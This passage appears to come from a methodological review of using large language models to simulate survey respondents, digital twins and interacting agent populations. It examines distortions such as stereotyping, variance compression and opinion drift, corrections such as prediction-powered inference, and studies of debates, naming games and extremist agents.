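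*Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* found a simple form of misrepresentation in 2023, which it named "hyper-accuracy distortion". The study asked simulated people general knowledge questions that most real people can't answer, such as the melting point of aluminium. With some of the more advanced models, including GPT-4, many simulated people gave the exact answer. Telling a model to play a particular person evidently did not stop it from using knowledge that the person would be unlikely to have.

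The error is easy to spot in trivia answers, but less obvious in simulations of how people choose a pension or respond to a tax. Many workers leave their pension in whatever fund their employer picked, often because they never looked at the alternatives. A simulated workforce that compares every fund would make automatic enrolment seem pointless. Simulated people can also be too certain. In Verasight's first test, they almost never answered "don't know", so people with no opinion about zoning appeared to have one.

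### Digital twins and the individuals they copy

Thin descriptions could in principle cause all of these distortions. A model that receives only a person's age, sex and party has to rely mostly on what is typical of people who share those traits. Digital twins test this explanation because they start with much more information about each person.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is the largest such test. The researchers built digital twins of real Americans from each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies with both the people and their twins, so they could compare each twin with the person it was based on. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

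The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was 0.20. At that level, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers ($0.20^2 = 0.04$). The twins were also only modestly more accurate than the underlying model given no information about the individual.

Simulated answers can score high on accuracy even when they correlate weakly with people's real answers. If half the people answer 3 on a five-point question and half answer 4, a program that always answers 4 is exactly right half the time and never off by more than one point. If we score accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the largest possible error, the program gets 87.5%, even though its answers contain no information about who would choose 3 and who would choose 4. A company that advertises "90% accurate" twins may be reporting this kind of score, so a buyer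 should ask what a program that ignores the individual would score.

The study identifies five distortions:

- *Stereotyping*: the twins' answers follow demographic traits more closely than the real people's answers do.
- *Insufficient individuation*: the twins differ too little from one another, which is variance compression at the level of individuals.
- *Representation bias*: the twins are more accurate for some kinds of people than for others.
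- *Ideological bias*: the twins lean towards certain views that their originals don't share to the same degree.
- *Hyper-rationality*: the twins are better informed or more logical than their originals.

The third of these affects whom the twins misrepresent. An early report on the project found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If a city consulted twins of its residents about bus fares, the twins would be less accurate for poorer residents, who are less able to afford a car.

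Model failure only partly explains the correlation of 0.20. People's answers to the same question vary over two weeks, so even a perfect twin could not reach a correlation of 1. The twins also had to predict outcomes unlike the questions used to build them, which is harder than predicting answers to another question from the same survey. Twins of 1,052 Americans did better on more familiar questions in the 2024 study by Park, Zou and colleagues. But the purpose of a twin is to answer new questions, since the original person has already answered the old ones.

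Digital twins' errors matter more when someone consults the twin of one particular customer or voter than when a study uses a large sample. Averaging across a large sample cancels out the twins' random errors, though not these five distortions. Gupta (2026), in the *Science News* article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also reported that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they are modelled on.

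### Where the distortions come from

Researchers have proposed three main causes of this misrepresentation: the text that models learn from, the tuning that makes them helpful, and the use of demographic prompts. The evidence partly supports each.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that text on the internet seldom says who wrote it, so a model will learn much of what it learns about blind people's views from sighted people who write about them. To test this, they asked members of each group to answer questions as themselves, and asked outsiders to answer as they imagined a member would. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. This is good evidence that models sometimes portray a group as outsiders see it. It is less direct evidence that missing labels are the cause, because nobody trained a second model on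 better-labelled text to see whether the problem went away.

They also trace flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text that actually follows. This part of the argument is weaker. If 70% of people in some situation say yes and 30% say no, a model with the standard objective gets an average penalty of

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

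when it predicts yes with a probability of 70%. If it predicts yes with a probability of 99%, the penalty rises to 1.39. The objective therefore favours a model that reproduces the real split. A model may fall short of this for groups it has seen little text about, but the objective itself doesn't push it towards unanimity.

**Tuning for helpfulness.** The second stage of training is a more likely source of unanimity. Developers have people, or another model, score the responses, and then adjust the model to produce higher-scoring ones without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, the ideal result of this process is

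$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the process resists change. Suppose the original model gives two opinions with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the first scores higher by twice $\beta$. After tuning, the probabilities are 92% and 8%. The scores reflect which response people like to get from an assistant, and that has no connection with how many people hold the opinion. The same process could explain excessive agreeableness and rationality, since people tend to prefer assistants that are pleasant and correct.

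*AI-generated survey data* summarises a 2023 comparison by Santurkar and colleagues between models and Pew surveys, in which tuning with human feedback made the match with public opinion worse. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests where the error arises. For example, a tuned model might correctly state that 60% of Texans support a policy, while 95 of its 100 simulated Texans support it. Such a model has evidently learned the right figure from its training text, but makes the error when it turns that knowledge into individual answers.

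Researchers shouldn't necessarily go back to untuned models, which are worse at following instructions, including the instruction to play a particular person. The models in the 2023 comparison are also several generations old, and developers have since changed their tuning methods.

A prompt that gives only a few demographic traits can make simulated answers vary too little, even if the model has complete information about the groups. If a researcher asks for the most likely answer from each person in the invented example, the best guess is 4 for every member of one group and 6 for every member of the other. The group averages are then correct, but answers don't vary within either group, so all of the variance is between the groups.

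Recht notes that simulations can match how survey answers vary between categories of people and still show no diversity within a category, so that all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog respond alike. He asks whether the model or the questions are at fault. The questions must be partly at fault, because a prompt that describes two people identically gives the model no information about how they differ.

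Thin prompts also explain why simulations do badly with people whose traits don't clearly predict their choices. *AI-generated survey data* reports that in the study by Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon samples, simulated and real vote choices had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94, but the method failed for independents. It is hard to predict a vote from the label "independent", whereas "Democrat" or "Republican" nearly settles it.

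But this explanation has two gaps. First, it can't explain a simulation that puts the group averages at 3 and 7, because a best guess from limited information would put them at 4 and 6. Something else must push the groups apart, perhaps training text in which people describe the other side in its most extreme form, or a prompt that mentions a person's party, making it seem relevant to every question. Second, it doesn't explain why the twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, which were given answers to more than 500 questions, still followed demographic traits too closely and differed too little from one another.

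## What richer data about real people corrects

If thin descriptions cause part of these distortions, simulated people should become more accurate when researchers put more about the real ones into the prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In November 2026 they released a new version under a new title, with the simulations rebuilt on Claude Opus 5.5. The study's figures below come from that version unless stated otherwise. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations, though the data predate the company.

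### Five descriptions of the same person

Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered life stories, families, work, health, money and politics. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

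The researchers simulated each participant with five different prompts and counted how often the simulated answer matched the real one on 150 survey questions. They had dropped 27 other questions that nearly repeated something in the interview. When a prompt contained survey answers, they removed the answers being predicted.

| Information used | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 35.2% |
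| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Age, sex, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

On 132 questions that public surveys had also asked, the demographic prompts matched 58.6% of answers, barely more than the 57.2% matched by giving everyone the sample's most common answer.

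Interviews and surveys did equally well overall but helped with different questions. Interviews were better for facts about work and background, and surveys were better for attitudes to civil liberties, gender and sexuality. Some of the interviews' advantage comes from simply retrieving what participants said. For example, a participant who mentions having been on disability for 17 years has effectively answered a question about having a supervisor at work. According to Claude's labels for 200 participants, they stated 10.5% of the answers outright in their interviews, and stated or implied 41.4%. On the remaining questions, the interview prompts still did five points better than the demographic ones.

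The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, had an advantage because the researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. Before this training, it matched 69.0%. A conventional statistical classifier with about 840 such answers per question reached 72.6%, almost the same as the best prompted simulation, which used no such answers. The 75.2% therefore indicates how well a model can fill gaps in a survey that many people have already taken, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would predict answers to new questions.

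### What "85% accurate" means

The 2024 version became known for the claim that its agents were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. This figure is a *normalized accuracy*:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the agent matches}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}.$$

The original agents, built with GPT-4o, matched 68.85% of participants' answers to 177 questions, so they got about 31% wrong. Participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.85, which measures the agents' accuracy relative to participants' own consistency and does not imply a 15% error rate.

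Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable because people change a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so not every mismatch is the agent's fault. But the result can sound more impressive than it is. In the new version, random guessing would have a normalized accuracy of about 44% (35.2 divided by 79.5), and the demographic prompts score 77%.

Normalized accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone is unsure about a question and has an 80% chance of saying yes each time they are asked. Two of their answers agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. An agent that always says yes matches 80% of their answers, so its normalized accuracy is 80/68, or about 118%. The new version's main text gives raw accuracy next to people's own consistency, a comparison that is easier to interpret.

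### How much of the distortion disappears

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions of the simulated sample as a whole. For each, they calculated the fraction of the gap between demographic prompts and real people that a richer method closed. For example, demographic prompts exaggerated the effects in the experiments by a factor of 8.2, and adding interviews and surveys reduced this to 4.9. A perfect simulation would score 1, so the richer prompts closed $(8.2-4.9)/(8.2-1) = 46\%$ of the gap.

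| Measure | Demographic prompt | Interview and surveys | Fine-tuned model | Real people | Gap closed by prompts / fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 | 50% / 64% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 | 57% / 67% |
| Distance between answer distributions (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 | 49% / 62% |
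| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 60% / 71% |
| Variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 21% | 14% | 64% / 77% |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 60% / 76% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 46% / 100% |
| Excess of money-maximising choices in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 | −4% / −7% |

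The median share of the gap closed is 53.5% for the richer prompts and 69% for the fine-tuned model. These results are more encouraging than those of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, in which full personas barely improved on demographic ones. Part of the reason may be that those twins answered less familiar questions, though the interviews here helped even without any answers from the same survey.

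The 100% for experimental effects overstates the fine-tuned model's accuracy because it is a median over five experiments. The model doubled the effect in one and predicted no effect in another. A model fine-tuned with only demographic information closed 86% of the gap, but it did so by erasing most of the effects. The prompted simulations still exaggerate effects, which would lead researchers to recruit too few people. Anyone who planned four of these experiments from the interview-based results would recruit between 3 and 20 people per condition, when detecting the real effects would require 21 to 145.

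The benefits also depend on the backbone model. With GPT-4o, the demographic prompts produced answers with 94% of the real spread, so richer data had little compression to correct. If a public survey already covers a question, looking up the result works better than simulating it. The published 2022 General Social Survey was closer to the participants' overall answers than any of the prompted simulations.

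### Choices with money at stake

Richer data did not help with the economic games. In one of them, four players each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. Players get back only fifty cents of each dollar they contribute, so they earn the most by keeping everything. Real participants contributed 74% of their money on average. Agents given both interviews and surveys contributed 56%, the same as those given demographic prompts.

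Across the five games, agents given interviews predicted who would be more generous only slightly better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.11. Participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. The interviews may lack the information needed to predict these choices. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Claude found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

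The study treats the low contributions as excessive rationality, but it seems at least as likely that they largely reflect a tendency to choose the middle. Without any information about a person, the model contributed half the money, and its simulated people stayed close to that default. The measure of rationality averages five games, so the 18-point shortfall in this one accounts for 0.036 of the 0.043 in the table. Fine-tuning replaced this tendency with a different one, and the fine-tuned model contributed about 90% for nearly everyone.

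### Correcting a result with a small human sample

Researchers who can question a few real people can measure the agents' bias and subtract it from the result, so they don't have to remove it from the agents.

Suppose 5,000 digital twins answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% say yes. The researchers put the same question to 200 real people, of whom 52% say yes, and to those people's own twins, of whom 61% do. The twins are nine points too high, so the corrected estimate is $60 - (61 - 52) = 51\%$. In general, if $f$ is a twin's answer and $y$ a real person's (1 for yes, 0 for no), the estimate is

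$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i),$$

with $N = 5{,}000$ twins in the large sample and $n = 200$ people in the small one. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the underlying logic to survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s.

*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, explains why studies still need some real respondents. An estimate from simulated answers alone is valid only if the simulation reproduces people's behaviour without error, which nobody can assume. The paper concludes that simulated subjects can amplify human ones but not fully replace them.

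How much they amplify depends on how well each twin predicts its own person. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f-y)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the twins in the example match their people 84% of the time, as the best prompted agents in the study by Park and colleagues did on yes-or-no questions. The standard error is then 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 people alone. A survey of about 310 people would be equally precise, so the 5,000 twins add as much precision as 110 more respondents would. If the twins match only 68% of the time, the standard error is 4.0 points, and the researchers would get a more precise estimate from the 200 people alone.

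A refinement avoids this loss, at least in reasonably large samples, by giving the twins less weight when they predict badly. If the simulated sample is very large and its answers have a correlation of $\rho$ with people's, $n$ real respondents then count for about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The twins that match 84% of the time have a correlation of about 0.69, which makes 200 people count as about 380. The same 200 people count as 208 at the correlation of 0.20 in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, and as 202 at the correlation of 0.11 in the economic games.

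Hullman and colleagues describe how Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) use this *effective sample size* to plan studies with a "mixed subjects design". Given a budget and the cost of each kind of answer, a researcher can work out how many people and how many simulated subjects to use. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* applies a similar idea to whole questionnaires. It uses past surveys to predict which questions the model will handle badly, so that more of the real respondents can answer those.

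The correction works only if the 200 people represent the same population as the 5,000 twins. If they all come from an online panel that attracts unusually political people, the result will be accurate for the panel but not for the country. The researchers also have to build both sets of twins the same way, from the same kinds of data, and keep the 200 people's answers to the question out of their twins' prompts. Otherwise the twins will look more accurate than they are, and the correction will be too small.

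It also corrects only the quantity the researchers measured. A group that makes up 12% of the population accounts for about 24 of the 200 people, too few to measure the twins' error for that group to within ten points. Researchers also can't measure the error when nobody can yet observe the outcome, such as drivers' response to a charge that no city has introduced.

### Asking for the whole distribution

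Another remedy, which needs no information about individuals, is to ask the model directly how a group's opinions divide. A model may estimate this division accurately even if it gives nearly all the group's simulated members the same answer. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) prompts a model for the probability of each answer and averages three responses. For a question about how much people trust vaccines, with four possible answers, the model might give 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05.

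Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, used data on 2,414 respondents to the World Values Survey to compare asking a model for the distribution of answers with the usual procedure, in which agents answer independently. The independent agents mostly chose the same option. Asking for the distribution kept a realistic spread of answers and raised a score for fidelity to the survey by 7 to 10 points in three families of models. It also takes one request instead of thousands.

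The two methods can be combined. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each persona gives its own probabilities, such as 30% for one answer and 70% for another, and the researchers average them. Researchers can also skip the written answer and read the probability the model assigns to each option as its next word. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that these probabilities can differ from the ones the model writes down, even in which answer is the most popular. A researcher with no data from real people has no obvious way to choose between the two.

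An accurate distribution of opinions doesn't show who holds which opinion. When Park and colleagues asked for probabilities, the demographic prompts produced well-calibrated ones, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% were correct about 70% of the time. But these predictions were only about 3% better than giving every participant the sample's overall distribution. With interviews and surveys, they were 28% better.

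Realistic survey answers may not carry over to behaviour either. Özkan found that in a booking task, a persona tuned to match the survey took the cheapest option about 80% of the time. Even high-income personas chose comfort only 32% of the time.

### What the accuracy costs in personal data

The most accurate simulations of individuals used the most sensitive material. The interview script includes questions about arrests, depression, drug use and debts. Park and colleagues restrict access to the transcripts, which they acknowledge are hard to anonymise.

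The researchers could have collected less interview data. When they randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three quarters of the advantage over demographic prompts. A bullet-point summary preserved 91% of that advantage. A shorter interview improves privacy, but a summary may not, because the facts that make it useful are often the ones a person would want to keep private.

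Estimates for a whole population need much less data about individuals. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no interviews or individual training records and can run on a laptop. On opinion surveys, about 6.1% of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, the same as for Claude Opus 5.5. On new questions, it did worse than Claude, with 4.7% compared with 3.3%.

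Statistical correction can remove bias from a total without life stories. If the researchers paired 200 people's answers with simple demographic prompts, the corrected estimate would still be right on average. But they would save few interviews with real people, because the saving depends on $\rho^2$, and raising $\rho$ takes detailed information about each person.

Detailed twins are also expensive to build. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, so 5,000 twins would cost $300,000 in payments alone. In the second round, an answer from a real participant cost about 12 cents, compared with less than one cent for a simulated answer. At those prices, a twin has to answer more than 500 questions before it pays for itself, so its owner has a reason to keep the transcript and keep using it.

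## How bias grows when simulated people interact

Richer data and a small human sample can correct errors in agents that answer on their own. But many simulations let agents talk to one another, as the villagers of Smallville did, so one agent's errors enter other agents' prompts. If one agent is slightly too favourable to a policy, the agents that read its messages become slightly more favourable too, and pass the error on in their own messages. The simulated society can therefore end up far more biased than any of its members seemed when researchers questioned them one at a time.

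### A small push, repeated

Suppose each agent holds an opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. In every round, it mixes its starting view with the current average view of its neighbours, and the backbone model adds a small push $b$ in one direction. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the starting view, agent $i$'s opinion in the next round is

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{x}_{\text{neighbours}}(t) + b.$$

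Suppose also that averaging over neighbours leaves the population mean unchanged, as it does when everyone has the same number of neighbours and influence runs both ways. After $t$ rounds, the mean has then moved by

$$\frac{b}{\lambda}\left(1-(1-\lambda)^t\right),$$

and it settles $b/\lambda$ away from where it began. With $b = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the shift is 0.1 points after one round, 0.34 after five and 0.5 in the end. An agent that ignored its neighbours would be off by only 0.1, which a test could easily miss. Interaction makes the error five times as large, and the multiplier grows as agents give more weight to one another.

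Like other simulation bias, the shift doesn't shrink when researchers add agents or rerun the simulation. Every run settles near the same wrong value, and a researcher may take that stability as a sign that the result is reliable.

Nobody has fitted this illustration to a real simulation, and a language model doesn't add a fixed number to an opinion. Its push may well fade as agents approach the model's default view, the one it expresses when the prompt gives it no particular character. We can represent this by replacing $b$ with a weight $k$ on the default view, taken from the neighbours' share. The mean then moves a fraction $k/(\lambda+k)$ of the way to the default. With $k = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, it moves a third of the way, compared with a tenth for an agent that answers alone.

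### Debates that drift towards the model's own view

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) found similar drift in an early study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Between rounds, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and the ratings were not added to the conversation. Another agent, whose only description was "You are an American", showed the model's default view.

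The default agent's position hardly changed. The partisans moved towards it, fastest in the first round, and on average they never crossed it. They moved in the same direction when the default agent was absent, and even when two Republicans talked only to each other. Real people may do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing policy with people who shared their politics.

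To test whether the model's own view was responsible, the researchers retrained a small model, Mistral 7B, on answers it had written as a Republican. They then reran the debates with the same character descriptions, and the end point shifted with the model's view. In the debate on racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on how strongly they had retrained the model. The models in this study are obsolete, and newer ones may stay in character better. But the retraining is unusually direct evidence that the end of a simulated debate can depend on the underlying model as well as on the people it is supposed to represent.

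### A preference that appears only in groups

In those debates, the model had a view before anyone spoke, and asking it a single question could reveal that view. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found a bias that such a question doesn't reveal. They used the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions arise. The program repeatedly draws two agents at random from a population of 24, and each picks a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. An agent sees its last five rounds in its prompt but isn't told that a larger population exists. A match earns the same points whatever the letter, so an agent with no history has no reason to prefer one.

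With ten letters to choose from, populations built on each of four models settled on a single shared letter, as did populations of 200. The researchers then limited the choice to Q and M, which made the cause easier to trace. The last two columns of the table come from another test, in which a committed minority always plays the letter that everyone else has abandoned.

| Model | Agents with no history that pick M | Populations that settle on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
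|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

If anything, Llama 3 agents leaned slightly towards Q on their first move, but all 40 of their populations settled on M. Claude's 26 to 14 split is less clear, because 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

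The preference comes from how agents respond to particular histories. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just matched and switch after a mismatch. But an agent that has failed with M and then with Q picks M next 85% of the time, while one that has failed with Q and then with M picks Q only 45% of the time. These figures would be equal if the letters were interchangeable to the model. By the third round, such asymmetries raise M's share to about 56%. Every agent that plays M makes M a better choice for its later partners, so the lead grows until nobody plays Q. In a sense, each agent does have the bias, but it appears only after certain histories of play, so testing one agent with an empty memory doesn't reveal it.

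The results for committed minorities vary even more. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of a group can overturn a convention, and thresholds in theoretical models range from 10% to 40%. In the simulated populations, the threshold ranged from 0% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on Q abandoned it even with no dissenters. These thresholds are rough, as they rest on ten runs each, or three for Llama 3. Still, if someone used such agents to estimate how many activists it takes to change a social norm, the answer would mostly reflect their choice of model. Flint Ashery and colleagues don't present the agents as substitutes for people, and they warn that collective bias would call for extra care in simulations that use agents that way.

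Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may agree only because their models' training data includes descriptions of such games in which players agree. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the situation resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and identified the best move after a match as repeating it.

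The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, responded the same year in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They report that every model they questioned took the game to have just two players. If each pair kept using the first letter it matched on, as the models recommend, the population would stay divided between letters.

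The objection somewhat weakens the finding that agents reach agreement at all. It doesn't explain why M won so often, since no textbook recommends M, or how a few dissenters could reverse an agreement that benefited everyone. The objection is more serious for simulations of famous situations with well-known outcomes. Flint Ashery and colleagues informally tested models on the ultimatum game, a widely studied bargaining experiment, and most models gave the published research as the basis for their choices.

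### Five extremists among 104 agents

Committed minorities also appear in simulations of public opinion. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EXAM, a framework for placing agents with fixed, extreme views in a simulated population. In its election scenario, 104 agents answer six questions on a seven-point scale, such as how willing they would be to support an outsider candidate or to share an unverified claim of electoral fraud. Five of the agents are extremists, instructed to always give the most extreme answer and to recruit others. The network links each agent to about six others. After each round, every ordinary agent writes a diary entry, which becomes part of its prompt for the next round.

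The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the extremists' position, in points.

| Backbone model | After one round | At the end | At the end, ordinary agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The first two columns include the extremists' five fixed answers, which would move the mean by 0.20 points even if nobody else changed their mind. This shift matters little for the first three models, but it makes up more than a fifth of Claude's final figure.

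The baseline is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues measure movement against a survey taken before the agents interacted, and they didn't run the opinion scenarios without extremists, so their figures can't separate the extremists' influence from a push that the model would have added anyway. In the drift model above, a population with no extremists also moves. A parallel run without extremists would have the same constant push, so subtracting one run from the other would remove it.

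Another result makes the missing comparison more important. In a scenario about a financial crisis, ordinary agents shifted by 2.79 points on average with one extremist and by 2.76 with ten. One extremist may be enough because the alarming message eventually reaches everyone through the network. Or much of the shift may come from the description of the crisis and from agents rereading their own worried diaries, and that part would have happened without any extremist.

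The researchers did run a comparison without extremists for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. With GPT-5.5, adding extremists who always betray reduced cooperation from 95.4% of moves to 83.0%. The extremists' own betrayals account for roughly 4.6 points of this 12.4-point drop, and the rest came from ordinary agents. In the sample records, ordinary agents mostly stopped cooperating with an extremist neighbour after the first betrayal, as many people would.

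It is hard to draw conclusions about people from the election result. After one round, the four models nearly agreed. Claude's agents then moved most of the way back, while the others stayed near the extremists, and the study has no human data to show which is more realistic. The agreement of three models is weak support for the larger figure, because models from different companies share many biases. It is also unclear which population the agents represent, since the example persona is a 33-year-old woman with an income in Chinese yuan who answers questions about seats in Congress. Chen and colleagues call the agents only approximate proxies for social actors and leave causal claims about real societies to future work. For now, the result is more useful as a warning to people who build simulations that their choice of model can change the size of an effect threefold.

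### Groups that are too friendly and partisans who are too partisan

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other about what simulated people are like. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) compared agents' chatroom conversations with those of real people. Across eight models, the agents repeated one another more, stayed longer on the first topics raised, used fewer words of disagreement and were generally more cheerful. Models built for step-by-step reasoning behaved more like people, and the tone of one, OpenAI's o3, did not differ significantly from that of one of the two sets of human chats.

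The agents were also unrepresentative of real people. Between 27% and 62% of the characters the models invented were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. People in farming and elementary occupations make up 40% of the real workforce but at most 6.4% of the invented one.

In a test with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, conversations became more cheerful as the group grew beyond five agents, up to 32. Bian and colleagues suggest that agents reinforce one another's politeness, which would be the drift model's push applied to tone. But the human conversations in the study were between pairs of paid volunteers, so the study provides no evidence of how the tone of a human group of 32 would compare. The chats also gave participants nothing to argue over.

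Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, found almost the reverse. They built agents from 1,186 real X users who had posted about the 2024 American election, and had each agent reply to the posts its user had replied to. Some agents received only a score for the user's political leaning, and others the user's biography and 30 past posts.

The additional material in the prompts made the agents more partisan than the real users they simulated. DeepSeek's replies as Republican users took the Republican side 95% of the time, up from about 45%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. About 96% of the real replies contained no hashtag, but the agents used some campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often as the real users did, and the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. Google's models also produced toxic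 replies more often than the real users, who did so about 5% of the time.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Park and colleagues that interviews reduce stereotyping, but the kind of data probably matters. Those interviews covered much more than politics, while Nudo and colleagues gave their agents posts from a political argument. A model given only someone's most political posts is unlikely to write anything else, and Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a user's general posts might have led to different results.

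The two studies are compatible because they test different stages of a simulation. Nudo's agents each wrote single replies to a heated thread and never talked to one another, so the exaggeration was there from the start. Bian's agents had long conversations on mostly ordinary topics, and each polite message made another more likely. In the drift model, the exaggeration affects the starting views $x_i(0)$, while the growing politeness arises during the rounds that follow.

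One simulation can easily contain both errors. In the earlier example, two groups really average 4 and 6 but start at 3 and 7 in the simulation. If every agent hears from a representative mix of the population and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the simulated groups end 0.8 points apart. The simulated gap therefore starts at twice the real gap and ends at less than half of it. Neither figure shows how far apart the real groups would be after talking, since real discussion can narrow or widen a gap.

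Friendly agreement can also produce extreme opinions. With three of the four models in EXAM's election scenario, more than three quarters of the agents ended within a point of the extremists' end of the scale.

### Exploring mechanisms instead of forecasting

Defenders of these simulations can reply that nobody should read them as forecasts. Social scientists have long used simple agent-based models to show that a mechanism could produce a pattern, without claiming that it did so in any particular town. A simulated society in which a few fanatics change everyone's mind might likewise show that this could happen, and the exact size of the change wouldn't matter.

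In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of 74 recent studies, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) largely accept this for exploratory work. They consider language-model agents valuable in educational games and defensible as a source of hypotheses, but see no methodological support for using them to make precise predictions. Even a hypothesis must be falsifiable, and the pattern behind it should persist under new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of model.

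The studies above meet these conditions only in part. In the naming game, a shared convention emerged with all four models, and the researchers also tried other prompts, so this finding meets the conditions well. Any particular threshold for a committed minority meets them poorly, because the threshold changes with the model. In EXAM, movement towards the extremists occurred with every model and every placement of the extremists, but Chen and colleagues have not yet tested independently written extremist profiles.

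The reply is weaker when nobody can identify the mechanism. In a simple agent-based model, the researcher wrote the rules and can remove them one at a time. A language model's response to a message depends on billions of learned numbers, so a shift in EXAM might reflect persuasion, obedience to forceful text or familiarity with stories about bank runs. Each explanation would have quite different implications for real people.

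Taillandier and colleagues propose a way to narrow this down. Researchers would replace each agent with a program that picks answers at random, in the same overall proportions as the agents did, and leave the rest of the simulation unchanged. If the simulated society still behaves the same way, the conversations between agents don't explain its behavior, however convincing they are to read. The proposal still needs testing in practice.

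### Keeping opinions outside the language model

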